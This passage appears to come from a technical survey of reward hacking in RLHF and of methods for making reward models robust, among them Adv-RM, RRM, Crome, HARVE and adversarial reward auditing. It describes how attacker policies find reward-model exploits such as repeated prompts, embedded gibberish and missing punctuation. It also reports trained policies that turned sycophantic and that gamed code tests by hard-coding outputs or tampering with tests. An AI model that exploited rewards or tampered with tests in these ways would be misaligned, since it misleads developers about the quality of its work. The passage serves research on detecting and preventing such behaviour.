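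Liu, Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that training on these pairs removes the influence of artifacts, but the proof has a gap. A reward model could satisfy every new label by scoring on-topic responses above off-topic ones, and still give the longer of two on-topic responses a higher score. The original pairs, which are still in the training data, would reinforce this preference for length. Comparisons between on-topic responses matter most, because a policy in training usually stays on topic. The method also treats anything that depends on the prompt as a sign of quality, so it does not discourage agreeing with the user's opinion, which depends on what the user wrote.

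In practice, the method reduced the preference for length. The researchers started with 700,000 preference pairs and added pairs that an ordinary reward model had scored inaccurately, for a total of 2.4 million. The ordinary model and the one trained on the larger set were both versions of Gemma-2-9b-it that read two responses together and estimate which is better, instead of scoring each separately. Training on the larger set raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The Chat Hard category improved most, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

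They then used the reward models for best-of-n sampling and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs. For DPO, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model chose the best and worst as the pair. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark compared the resulting responses with GPT-4's. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often they would win if both models' responses were equally long.

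| Reward model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
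| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

Under DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points and the plain win rate by 2. Most of the length-controlled gain came from winning about as often with much shorter responses. This is still a reduction in reward hacking, since padding is one of the most common ways to exploit a reward model. ODIN, an older method that separates length but no other feature from quality, achieved most of the same length-controlled gain. It also scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (8.39 to 8.31). The tie pairs contributed little, and leaving them out raised RRM's MT-Bench score to 8.44.

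The best-of-n results are more relevant to exploitation. Going from 8 samples to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.7 points with the ordinary reward model and by 15.1 with RRM, so extra optimization helped much more with RRM. But neither win rate had started to fall, and without a gold reward the experiment can't show when either would.

In another test, Liu, Xiong and colleagues planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then retrained both reward models. They then added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of the candidates in best-of-n sampling. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. This is a clean test of whether selection exploits a known flaw, but it doesn't show whether a policy would find the flaw in training, because the researchers inserted the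 phrase themselves. DPO doesn't test this much either, because the reward model labeled the starting model's responses and never scored the policy's responses as it changed.

### Holding scores near zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained policies with online reinforcement learning. Their method only adds a term to the reward model's loss and needs no altered or borrowed text.

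A reward model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its last layer multiplies this by a list of weights to produce a score. If the hidden state's norm (its length as a vector) doubles while its direction stays the same, the score doubles too. On a correctly ranked pair, the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 0.05 to 0.002 when the difference in scores goes from 3 to 6, so training can reduce the loss by increasing the norms without learning anything new about quality. Hong and colleagues report that the norms end up widely spread, and call this the main source of over-optimization.

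Over-optimization here means that the reward model keeps improving on data like its training set while getting worse on unfamiliar data. This is overfitting, and it can happen before any policy is trained against the reward model.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, pushes the sum of all the scores in each training batch toward zero. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 for a pair give the same Bradley–Terry loss as 1.2 and 0.4, but they add 21.6 to the sum instead of 1.6. The regularization therefore discourages large scores unless other scores in the batch cancel them, as 10 and −10 do. Subtracting a constant from all the scores for one prompt doesn't affect the policy, because policy training only compares responses to the same prompt. If the method reduces hacking, it must do so by limiting outliers among those responses.

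The method improved the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter reward models by more than 5% on RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle errors and differences in style. Hong and colleagues then trained policies with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, responses were 40% shorter and the win rate was 7% higher. In a separate experiment, policies trained on the regularized reward models also agreed better with a gold preference model.

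Hong and colleagues provide stronger evidence about training than Wu and colleagues or RRM, but about a different kind of robustness. They tested their reward models on four sets of ordinary responses, which combined familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. A reward model that does better on these sets generalizes better, but an attacker who searches for its weaknesses might still find them just as easily.

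### Editing a reward model after training

Two projects from 2026 edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's last layer. To find out what to change, the researchers built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each contain a good response and a flawed one designed to look just as good. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, lawyers wrote or revised the good responses. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one with a specific fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure.

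Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but they did much worse on some faults. When the bad response was missing its caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the good response higher only 21% of the time.

For each of the kinds of fault that a reward model handled worst, the researchers took the pairs that had fooled it and averaged the change in hidden state from the good response to the flawed one, which gave a direction associated with that fault. They then reduced the last layer's weights along these directions. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, one for legal accuracy and one for a confident tone, with weights of 4 and 3. If the pairs that fooled the model differed only in tone, an edit of strength 1 would change the weights to 4 and 0, and tone would no longer affect the reward.

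In the paper's detailed results, the edits raised average accuracy on the targeted faults from 62% to 86%, a gain of about 24 points, although the paper's text gives the gain as 21.1. Fine-tuning on the same examples was less effective for every reward model. On faults that the edits did not target, accuracy rose for five reward models and fell slightly for three, although the text reports a rise for all eight. The targeted faults also seem to involve more than general style, because removing only a general style direction left average accuracy on them about the same, while removing the full directions raised it by 17 points.

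Liu, Bo and colleagues chose a strength between 1.10 and 2.50 for each of the eight reward models, which is more than is needed to make the reward model indifferent. In the two-number example, a strength of 2.50 would change the weight on confident tone from 3 to −4.5, and a policy could then increase its reward by sounding unsure. Whether that happens is unknown because they trained no policy on the edited reward models, which they list as a limitation.

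*Preference Instability in Reward Models* presents two interventions that use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers recorded which features became more active when they paraphrased responses or inserted misleading warnings and reassurances. The first method, steering, suppresses the 200 features whose activity increased most. The second, residual correction, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds an adjustment to its score. The adjustment is trained to restore the right ranking on altered pairs and to stay near zero on unaltered ones.

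They tested both on pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly until the alteration reversed its preference. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 on a set of harmlessness comparisons:

| Method | Alteration | Altered pairs corrected | Unaltered pairs still correct | RewardBench 2 (87.0% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
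| Steering | Inserted text | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Residual correction | Paraphrase | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| Residual correction | Inserted text | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

Residual correction worked well against inserted text, and still corrected 68.7% of pairs when the inserted sentences were of a kind it had not been trained on. Against paraphrases, both methods corrected less than a third of the pairs. On another reward model, suppressing 200 randomly chosen features corrected 34.8% of paraphrased pairs, compared with 35.4% for the selected features, so steering's modest success with paraphrases may depend little on which features are suppressed. Steering also cut a 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to about 60%.

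The altered pairs had fooled the original reward model, and the researchers did not run a new attack on the corrected one. Training a policy would be a harder test, because the policy would be searching for errors in the corrected scores. The researchers did not train one, and they leave the use of these features during RLHF to future work.

### When a reward model ignores too much

A reward model can also learn to ignore differences that matter. Researchers documented this fault in image classifiers before anyone looked for it in reward models. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks are too sensitive to changes irrelevant to their task and not sensitive enough to many relevant ones. Adversarial training can make this insensitivity worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial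 Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to withstand small alterations were more likely than ordinary ones to miss an alteration that changed the correct answer.

Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness does not prevent a model from ignoring changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led people to put them in a different class. Certain classifiers were guaranteed to give the same answer after these changes, so they misclassified the changed images.

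If a paraphrase used in training changes the meaning, the reward model can learn to ignore a difference that matters. Suppose people give a 4 to a response that says "take at most two tablets a day" and a 2 to one that says "take two tablets a day." If the training treats the second as a paraphrase of the first, Wu and colleagues' penalty with a = 10 shrinks the gap between their scores to about 0.1. With β at 0.25, a 2-point gap would make the first response about 3,000 times as likely relative to the second as it was at the start, while a gap of 0.1 would make it only 1.5 times as likely.

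This alone gives the careless answer no advantage, so it isn't yet reward hacking. But if the reward model also gives confident answers 0.2 undeserved points, the careless answer scores higher. The same bias would be too small to matter if the scores differed by 2 points. Tests with meaning-preserving changes would not reveal the problem, because they only check that the reward model ignores what it should ignore.

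One way to avoid this is to train on both relevant and irrelevant differences between responses. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, point out that paraphrasing can accidentally change a response's content. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites responses to be better or worse on one quality at a time. These pairs train the reward model to respond to those qualities. To train it to ignore irrelevant features, Crome moves pairs of responses to an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties, much as RRM does. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as reducing the influence of irrelevant features and Crome as increasing the influence of relevant ones, though Crome's tie pairs also reduce the influence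 of irrelevant features.

With one base model, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, versus 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for an ordinary reward model. It also did best on 21 of 23 changes in a reconstruction of reWordBench. Versions also trained on tie pairs were more robust than a version trained only to notice quality.

Srivastava and colleagues trained no policy on Crome, but they did compare it with RRM in best-of-n sampling, with GPT-4 as the judge:

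| Responses sampled (n) | Crome wins | RRM wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |

Crome's developers interpret the steady gains as a sign that it copes with rare flaws, which larger samples are more likely to contain. But Crome's share of the comparisons that had a winner stays at about two-thirds from n = 4 to n = 32. If its main advantage were resistance to errors that appear only under stronger optimization, that share should have grown. A reward model that was just better at judging ordinary responses would produce the same pattern.

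## Training reward models on exploits found by an adversarial policy

Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, used reinforcement learning to find a reward model's errors, whereas tests with paraphrases, borrowed responses and planted phrases start from a researcher's guess about what those errors are. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that a reward model overrates, adds those responses to the preference data as rejected examples, and trains a new reward model on that data. They attacked the new reward model to test its adversarial robustness and trained policies on it to test for reward hacking.

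### How the attacker is rewarded

An attacker that only maximized the reward model's score would be an ordinary policy, and many of its high-scoring responses would be good. Adv-RM therefore uses a second reward model to help identify which high scores are undeserved. In the synthetic experiments, the two reward models learned from the same preference data and differed only in the random seed that set its order.

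Write r1 for the score from the target reward model and r2 for the score from the second one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T be the average target score of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

r1 − λ · r2, if r1 is above T

r1 − 25, otherwise

with λ set to 8, 10 or 12. (The paper gives the constant as −25 and subtracts it. Taken literally, that would reward the attacker for missing the threshold, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

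Here are some invented scores for the question about the South African president, with T = 0.2 and λ = 10:

| Response | Target score | Second score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, Cyril Ramaphosa | 1.2 | 1.0 | −8.8 |
| "Jacob Zuma" | −0.8 | −1.0 | −25.8 |
| The question repeated three times | 1.1 | −2.0 | 21.1 |

The correct answer gets little reward because both reward models score it highly. The response "Jacob Zuma" scores below the threshold and receives the 25-point penalty. Repeating the question gets the most reward because the target model scores it highly and the second model doesn't, so reinforcement learning makes such responses more common.

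The attack needed both the threshold and the large λ. Without the threshold, its success rate fell from 92.9% to zero. In the example, text that scored −3 with the target and −4 with the second model would then earn 37 points, so the attacker would write text that fools neither model. With equal weights on the two scores, the success rate was 16.4%. A very good answer that scored 4.0 and 0.9 would then earn 3.1, as much as the repeated question. At λ = 10 it earns −5.

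The next step filters the responses that the attacker generated during training. It keeps a response if its target score is above T and its value of r1 − λ · r2 is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. If that average were −1.8 and the standard deviation 9.2, the repeated question would be 2.5 standard deviations above the average and would pass. With λ this large, r2 determines nearly all of the value, so the filter mostly keeps responses that the second reward model scores very low.

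Each surviving response becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The chosen response is one of the starting model's responses that the target scores above average. No person labels the pairs. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the procedure once. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

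### Disagreement as a sign of a bad response

Researchers had used disagreement between reward models before, mostly as a penalty during policy training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how Coste and colleagues trained several proxy reward models and had the policy maximize either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods reduced reward hacking in the gold-reward setup of Gao and colleagues. Later ensembles needed fewer resources because they gave each member a small set of extra weights instead of training several full reward models.

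Bukharin and colleagues tested when disagreement indicates low quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 among the starting model's ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacker's. The target reward model's scores were similar in the two sets, so they don't explain the difference.

Part of the contrast probably arises because disagreement varies more widely among the attacker's responses, which makes a weak relation easier to see. Either way, disagreement provides little information about a response unless the disagreement is very large. Penalizing disagreement on every response during training would therefore add mostly noise until the policy had drifted a long way. Using disagreement only to pick out extreme cases avoids this problem.

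### What the attack finds

In the synthetic setup, the gold reward was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on its labels. An attack meets the standard criterion if the proxy and the gold reward rank two responses in opposite orders, which can happen by chance when the responses are similar. A strict criterion therefore also requires the proxy to score the adversarial response above the starting model's average and the gold reward to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below the starting model's average.

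| Attack | Standard, training prompts | Strict, training prompts | Standard, test prompts | Strict, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary overoptimization | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Swapping in synonyms | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary overoptimization here means training a policy on the proxy for 150 steps, three times as long as the policy took to reach its best gold reward. Adv-RM generated four responses per prompt and kept the one with the most disagreement. The synonym and style attacks used many more tries per prompt but did far worse.

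The researchers also attacked three of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench. Four annotators, who did not know which attack had produced which response, judged 50 samples per method. Two language models judged a larger set, and a judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Overoptimization, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
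|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model favored long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model favored responses without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on each Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. A developer therefore can't harden one reward model with failures collected from another, and has to run the attack again for each.

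The success rates also affect the retraining, because the method labels every attack response as the worse one without checking. At an 83% success rate, about one pair in six would have a rejected response that people did not consider worse. Checking the labels with a language model could make the training data worse. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, so filtering with it would have removed most of the genuine failures. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses fool such judges too.

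### Training policies on the retrained reward models

Across three random seeds in the synthetic setup, policies trained on the Adv-RM reward model reached a higher gold reward than policies trained on the ordinary one and showed little sign of overoptimization. Their responses also showed little tendency to keep getting longer. Their peak gold reward was only slightly higher, and most of the benefit came later in training, when the gold reward of policies trained on the ordinary model was falling.

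In a second setup, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the original human preferences and had Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model evaluate the policies on 128 held-out prompts. With Adv-RM, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with the ordinary reward model. Training with Adv-RM was also more stable than with two ensembles or with RRM, the method that borrows responses from other prompts and a strong baseline. One ensemble averaged the reward models' scores, and the other also subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

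These results are stronger evidence of transfer to training than Tamber and colleagues' small gains with a language-model judge, because the ordinary policies clearly passed their peak and the hardened reward model delayed the decline. But the gold reward in the synthetic runs comes from the same Nemotron model that gives high scores to gibberish inside long responses, so its scores for very strange text aren't fully reliable.

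Retraining cost almost nothing in ordinary accuracy:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

The overall gain of 0.7 points is weak evidence of improvement, because Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep. But such a small gain is some evidence against the alternative explanation that the new reward model was much better at judging ordinary responses.

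Two rounds of Adv-RM take three times as much compute as conventional RLHF. Conventional RLHF took 224 GPU-hours, 32 to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. This total seems to leave out the second reward model that Adv-RM also needs, which would add at least 32 more if the developer didn't already have one.

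### Why extreme failures might help against mild ones

It isn't obvious why correcting the reward model on terrible responses delayed the decline. The policy that trained for 150 steps on the ordinary proxy was well past its peak, yet only 2.9% of its attempts met the strict criterion on the training prompts and 1.3% on the test prompts. If the starting model's gold scores follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of its responses fall that low, so this policy produced terrible responses about as often as a model with no RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues report that the overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

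Training on some exploits may also reduce a reward model's vulnerability to others. High scores for repeating the prompt and for using too many headings may both come from responding to how a text looks instead of whether it answers the question. A thousand extreme examples could weaken that tendency in general, much as in the calculation where halving the advantage of every variety of padding worked as well as removing 99 varieties out of 100. The lack of length growth in the synthetic runs is consistent with this explanation. It would also be consistent with a simpler one, that the attacker's responses tended to be long and training on the pairs made the reward model penalize length. Comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses would show which explanation is correct.

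The way the attacker trains may also matter. It starts from the same Llama model as the policy, uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and keeps responses from throughout its training. Some of these may be responses that an ordinary policy would produce with further training. According to the theory of Dandapanthula and colleagues, labels are most useful on such responses. The filter works against this because it discards all responses with ordinary levels of disagreement.

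The exploits themselves may have hardly mattered. In every added pair, the chosen response comes from the starting model and the rejected one is very unlike anything the starting model would write. A reward model can fit all 1,000 pairs by learning to prefer text that resembles the starting model's. Its scores would then act like an extra KL penalty, which would be expected to make the decline start much later and barely raise the peak, as the experiment found. A control could test this by using rejected responses that are equally strange but that the target already scores low. If policies trained on the resulting reward model went just as long before declining, the search for exploits would have been unnecessary.

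The ablations give some evidence about these explanations but don't settle which is right. About 1,000 pairs gave the best final policy, and adding more made it worse. If each pair fixed a separate flaw, more pairs should have helped. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacker's responses because they are not very diverse. That is consistent with the reward model learning a general lesson from a few examples. But if adding pairs strengthened the pull toward the starting model, the policy would also get worse once that pull became too strong.

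Gains also stopped after two rounds, when the attack stopped working and so produced no more exploits to train on. But in the runs on human preferences, "two to three times as many steps" implies that the policies eventually fell back to the starting model's level. If so, they were exploiting errors that the attack could no longer find. The remaining ablations, of the threshold, the weights and the filter, measured only attack success. Nobody has reported how policies perform when the retraining includes the milder failures that the filter removes.

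### Errors that both reward models share

The attack misses responses that all the reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a flattering answer deserves a low score but gets 2.0 from the target and 1.8 from the second model. The attacker's reward for it is 2 − (10 × 1.8) = −16, so training steers the attacker away from flattery. An ordinary policy doesn't face this penalty and can still learn to flatter. The problem is worst when the two models have the same training data, as in the synthetic experiments, because both will learn any preference that the data teaches.

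A second reward model trained on different data or with a different architecture would share fewer errors with the first, but some would remain. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues does not need a second model, because scrambling the attacker's output makes the text worthless regardless of the score any reward model gives it. The scrambled text could supply rejected examples with very reliable labels, though an ordinary policy is unlikely to write text of this kind.

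### Using the reward model to find its own failures

Pathmanathan and Huang also avoid a second reward model by using the target's own scores to guide their search for failures. Their method, REFORM, requires knowing in advance whether a response is good or bad. They get bad responses from a language model trained on the preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to produce the kind of response people rejected. They get good ones from a model trained on the same data with the original labels.

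For a good response that should score too low, the method looks at the most probable next words and picks the one with the smallest value of

score of the text so far − α · log(probability of the word)

Suppose the reply to a request for bomb-making instructions has reached "It's", and the candidates for the next word are "dangerous", with probability 0.6 and a score of 1.0, and "DANGEROUS", with probability 0.1 and a score of −0.5. The method chooses the candidate with the lower value. At α = 0.5 the values are 1.26 and 0.65, so it chooses "DANGEROUS". At α = 2 they are 2.02 and 4.1, so it chooses "dangerous". With a larger α, the text stays more natural but the method finds fewer failures. For bad responses, the method looks for words that raise the score instead.

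It applies this search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fits best, which earlier work had found to be especially influential, and keeps only the new responses that reverse the ranking. This takes much less compute than training an attacker and needs far less data than RRM, which made the same datasets eight times as large. When Pathmanathan and Huang tested a version on a larger Qwen model, the search exploited a weakness with multilingual text that the Mistral model didn't have. Like the weak transfer of Adv-RM's attacks, this suggests that developers have to search each reward model separately.

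The failures that matter for reward hacking are bad responses with high scores. The search had no clear advantage in finding these over random changes or prompts based on known attributes, but it was much better at finding good responses with low scores. Correcting those scores can still help, because exploits then get less reward relative to good responses. However, the labels come from language models trained on the same preferences as the reward model, so any bias toward flattery in those preferences carries over to the labels.

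### Labels from an automatic check

In mathematics, a program can sometimes supply the label, so the label doesn't depend on another model's judgment. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The generator rewrites a correct step. It earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the new step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the new step is still correct. Automatic checks decide whether the new step is wrong by comparing its algebra, numbers and units with those of the original.

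This method switches between training the generator and training the reward model every five updates, whereas Adv-RM freezes the reward model while the attacker trains. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps. The rest are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, with the earlier ones included so that the reward model doesn't forget old errors. The generator's errors became subtler over time. On a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, it miscounted the odd faces early in training. Later its arithmetic was correct, but it took a plain average of two probabilities that needed different weights.

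The researchers then used the reward model, together with a reward for correct final answers, to train Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached 86.8%, compared with 83.0% using a process reward model trained without an adversary and 80.0% using final answers alone. On JEEBench, which was unlike the training problems, accuracy was 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%, respectively. These sizable gains came from a better training signal, but the results don't show whether or when any of the policies began to exploit its reward. A policy could raise the reward by writing more steps, because the scores of all the steps were added up, though the reward for correct answers would have limited the damage.

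Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to process reward models and used it to guide other models as they wrote solutions to problems. With GPT-OSS-120B writing the solutions, accuracy averaged 76.1% over five benchmarks. The paper lists 77.2% for a majority vote among sampled answers, but its individual scores for that method average 75.3%, so the adapted Adv-RM was slightly ahead. Juneja and colleagues' own method averaged about 83%. This is weak evidence against Adv-RM, because its developers designed it for general responses and not for single steps of reasoning, but it does show that the approach doesn't transfer to a new setting without effort.

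Juneja and colleagues' reward model accepted some solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that used the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. The automatic checks were supposed to cover such conditions. Juneja and colleagues think the generator rarely produced such errors, so the reward model had little chance to learn about them.

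### Retraining on the policy's own exploits

The obvious way to make the examples match what a policy will write is to take them from a policy that has already hacked the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried this with a system called Dynalize, which lists the behaviors a policy exploits during training and keeps responses that show them. The researchers retrained the reward model on pairs, matching each of these responses with another response to the same prompt that showed none of the listed behaviors and scored in the top quarter.

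The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set, and policies still hacked it. As before, scores on MindEval, the benchmark used to measure quality, rose at first and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Most of the exploits differed from those in the first run. The retraining had apparently fixed the flaws it targeted, but the policy found others, as in the example where correcting gibberish led the policy to write padded answers.

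The Dynalize result is the most direct evidence against expecting much from Adv-RM's approach, though the two results are compatible. Adv-RM only delayed the decline, and it had a second round to find the exploits that replaced the first ones, whereas the Dynalize experiment retrained the reward model once. Still, if examples from the policy itself helped so little, it is harder to believe that Adv-RM's much stranger examples worked by removing the particular exploits they contained.

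Repeatedly repairing a reward can create new problems. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) grades answers with written rubrics instead of a learned score, and each round it sends the cases with the largest disagreement to a repair step. A language model sorted all 12,191 cases from the paper's training runs by cause. The causes included ambiguous rubrics, fabricated citations and faulty answer keys. In other cases, the rubric had ranked the answers defensibly and the proposed correction was wrong, so large disagreement doesn't guarantee that the reward is at fault. In 44 cases, the policy had exploited criteria left over from an earlier repair.

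The Dynalize paper concludes that developers should detect and penalize exploits while the policy is training, and Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*.

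## Robustness methods applied while the policy is being trained

A reward model made robust before policy training stays fixed while the policy continues to search for errors in it, as happened in the Dynalize and Adv-RM experiments. Several groups have therefore applied defenses during policy training, by discounting suspicious rewards, collecting new labels as the policy changes, or limiting how much the policy can gain from doubtful scores. Some of these methods leave the reward model as easy to fool as before, so a drop in reward hacking is not always evidence that the reward model's adversarial robustness carries over to policy training.

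### An auditor that discounts suspicious rewards

Beigi and colleagues call their method Adversarial Reward Auditing. The reward model stays frozen throughout. In the first stage, a policy called the hacker learns to write high-scoring responses, while a small network called the auditor learns to recognize the ones that exploit the reward model. The auditor takes the reward model's hidden state as input, rather than the text, and outputs A, the estimated probability that the response is genuinely good.

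The auditor learns from good and bad examples. The good ones are preferred responses from the preference data, which the researchers also check against a measure of quality for the task. The bad ones come from the hacker. Since some of the hacker's high-scoring responses really are good, the researchers calculate how suspicious each one is:

(1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one. C compares how the hidden state changes from the rejected response to the hacker's response with how it changes from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 if the two changes are in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the South African example, the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. If the hacker's response scores 2.8, G is 1.6/0.8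 = 2. The result is 0.2 if C is 0.9, and 1.8 if C is 0.1. Only responses with a high result become bad examples.

The hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 · log A, where A is the auditor's rating, with a KL penalty to keep the text plausible. A response rated 0.9 loses 0.05 points and one rated 0.1 loses 1.15, so the hacker learns exploits that the auditor misses. After a warm-up, the auditor trains only when the hacker is evading it. Its training data include old responses that evaded it, so that it doesn't forget them.

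In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward

score · A^γ

with γ set to 2 or 3. Among high-scoring responses, the auditor's average rating was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The rule works only for positive scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it almost to zero, which rewards the exploit, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero point.

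These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Code passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
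| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model once on the hacker's responses, then used it to train a policy without the auditor. Sycophancy was 10.7 points lower and code gaming 11.4 points lower than with a KL penalty alone, at about the same helpfulness. Training the reward model on the hacker's exploits therefore reduced faults that ordinary policies develop. The comparison doesn't include an attack on the retrained reward model, so it doesn't measure how much more robust the model became. Beigi and colleagues attribute the advantage over Adv-RM to the biases that Adv-RM's two reward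 models share.

Auditing reduced sycophancy by another 6.7 points and code gaming by another 13.9. The auditor is frozen in the second stage, so score · A^γ is a fixed reward that a policy can keep searching for errors. This conflicts with Beigi and colleagues' argument that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix the policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor works throughout training. They justify freezing the auditor on the ground that it has already faced an opponent trying to evade it, which is harder to withstand than ordinary training. That may be right, and the auditor had also trained against many successive versions of the hacker. In their runs, true performance under ordinary training peaked early and then fell on the length task, and fell below the starting model's on the coding task. With auditing, it kept improving or stayed in step with the reward, though longer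 runs would be needed to test whether that lasts.

The auditor may also be learning who wrote a response, because its good examples come from the dataset and its bad ones from the hacker. When the researchers skipped the filter and treated every response from the hacker as an exploit, sycophancy still fell to 40.3% and code gaming to 27.9%. To the extent that the auditor is detecting authorship, it would be another penalty for drifting from the data. But auditing lowered helpfulness by less than one point, compared with nine for the plain KL penalty, so the auditor is at least much more selective.

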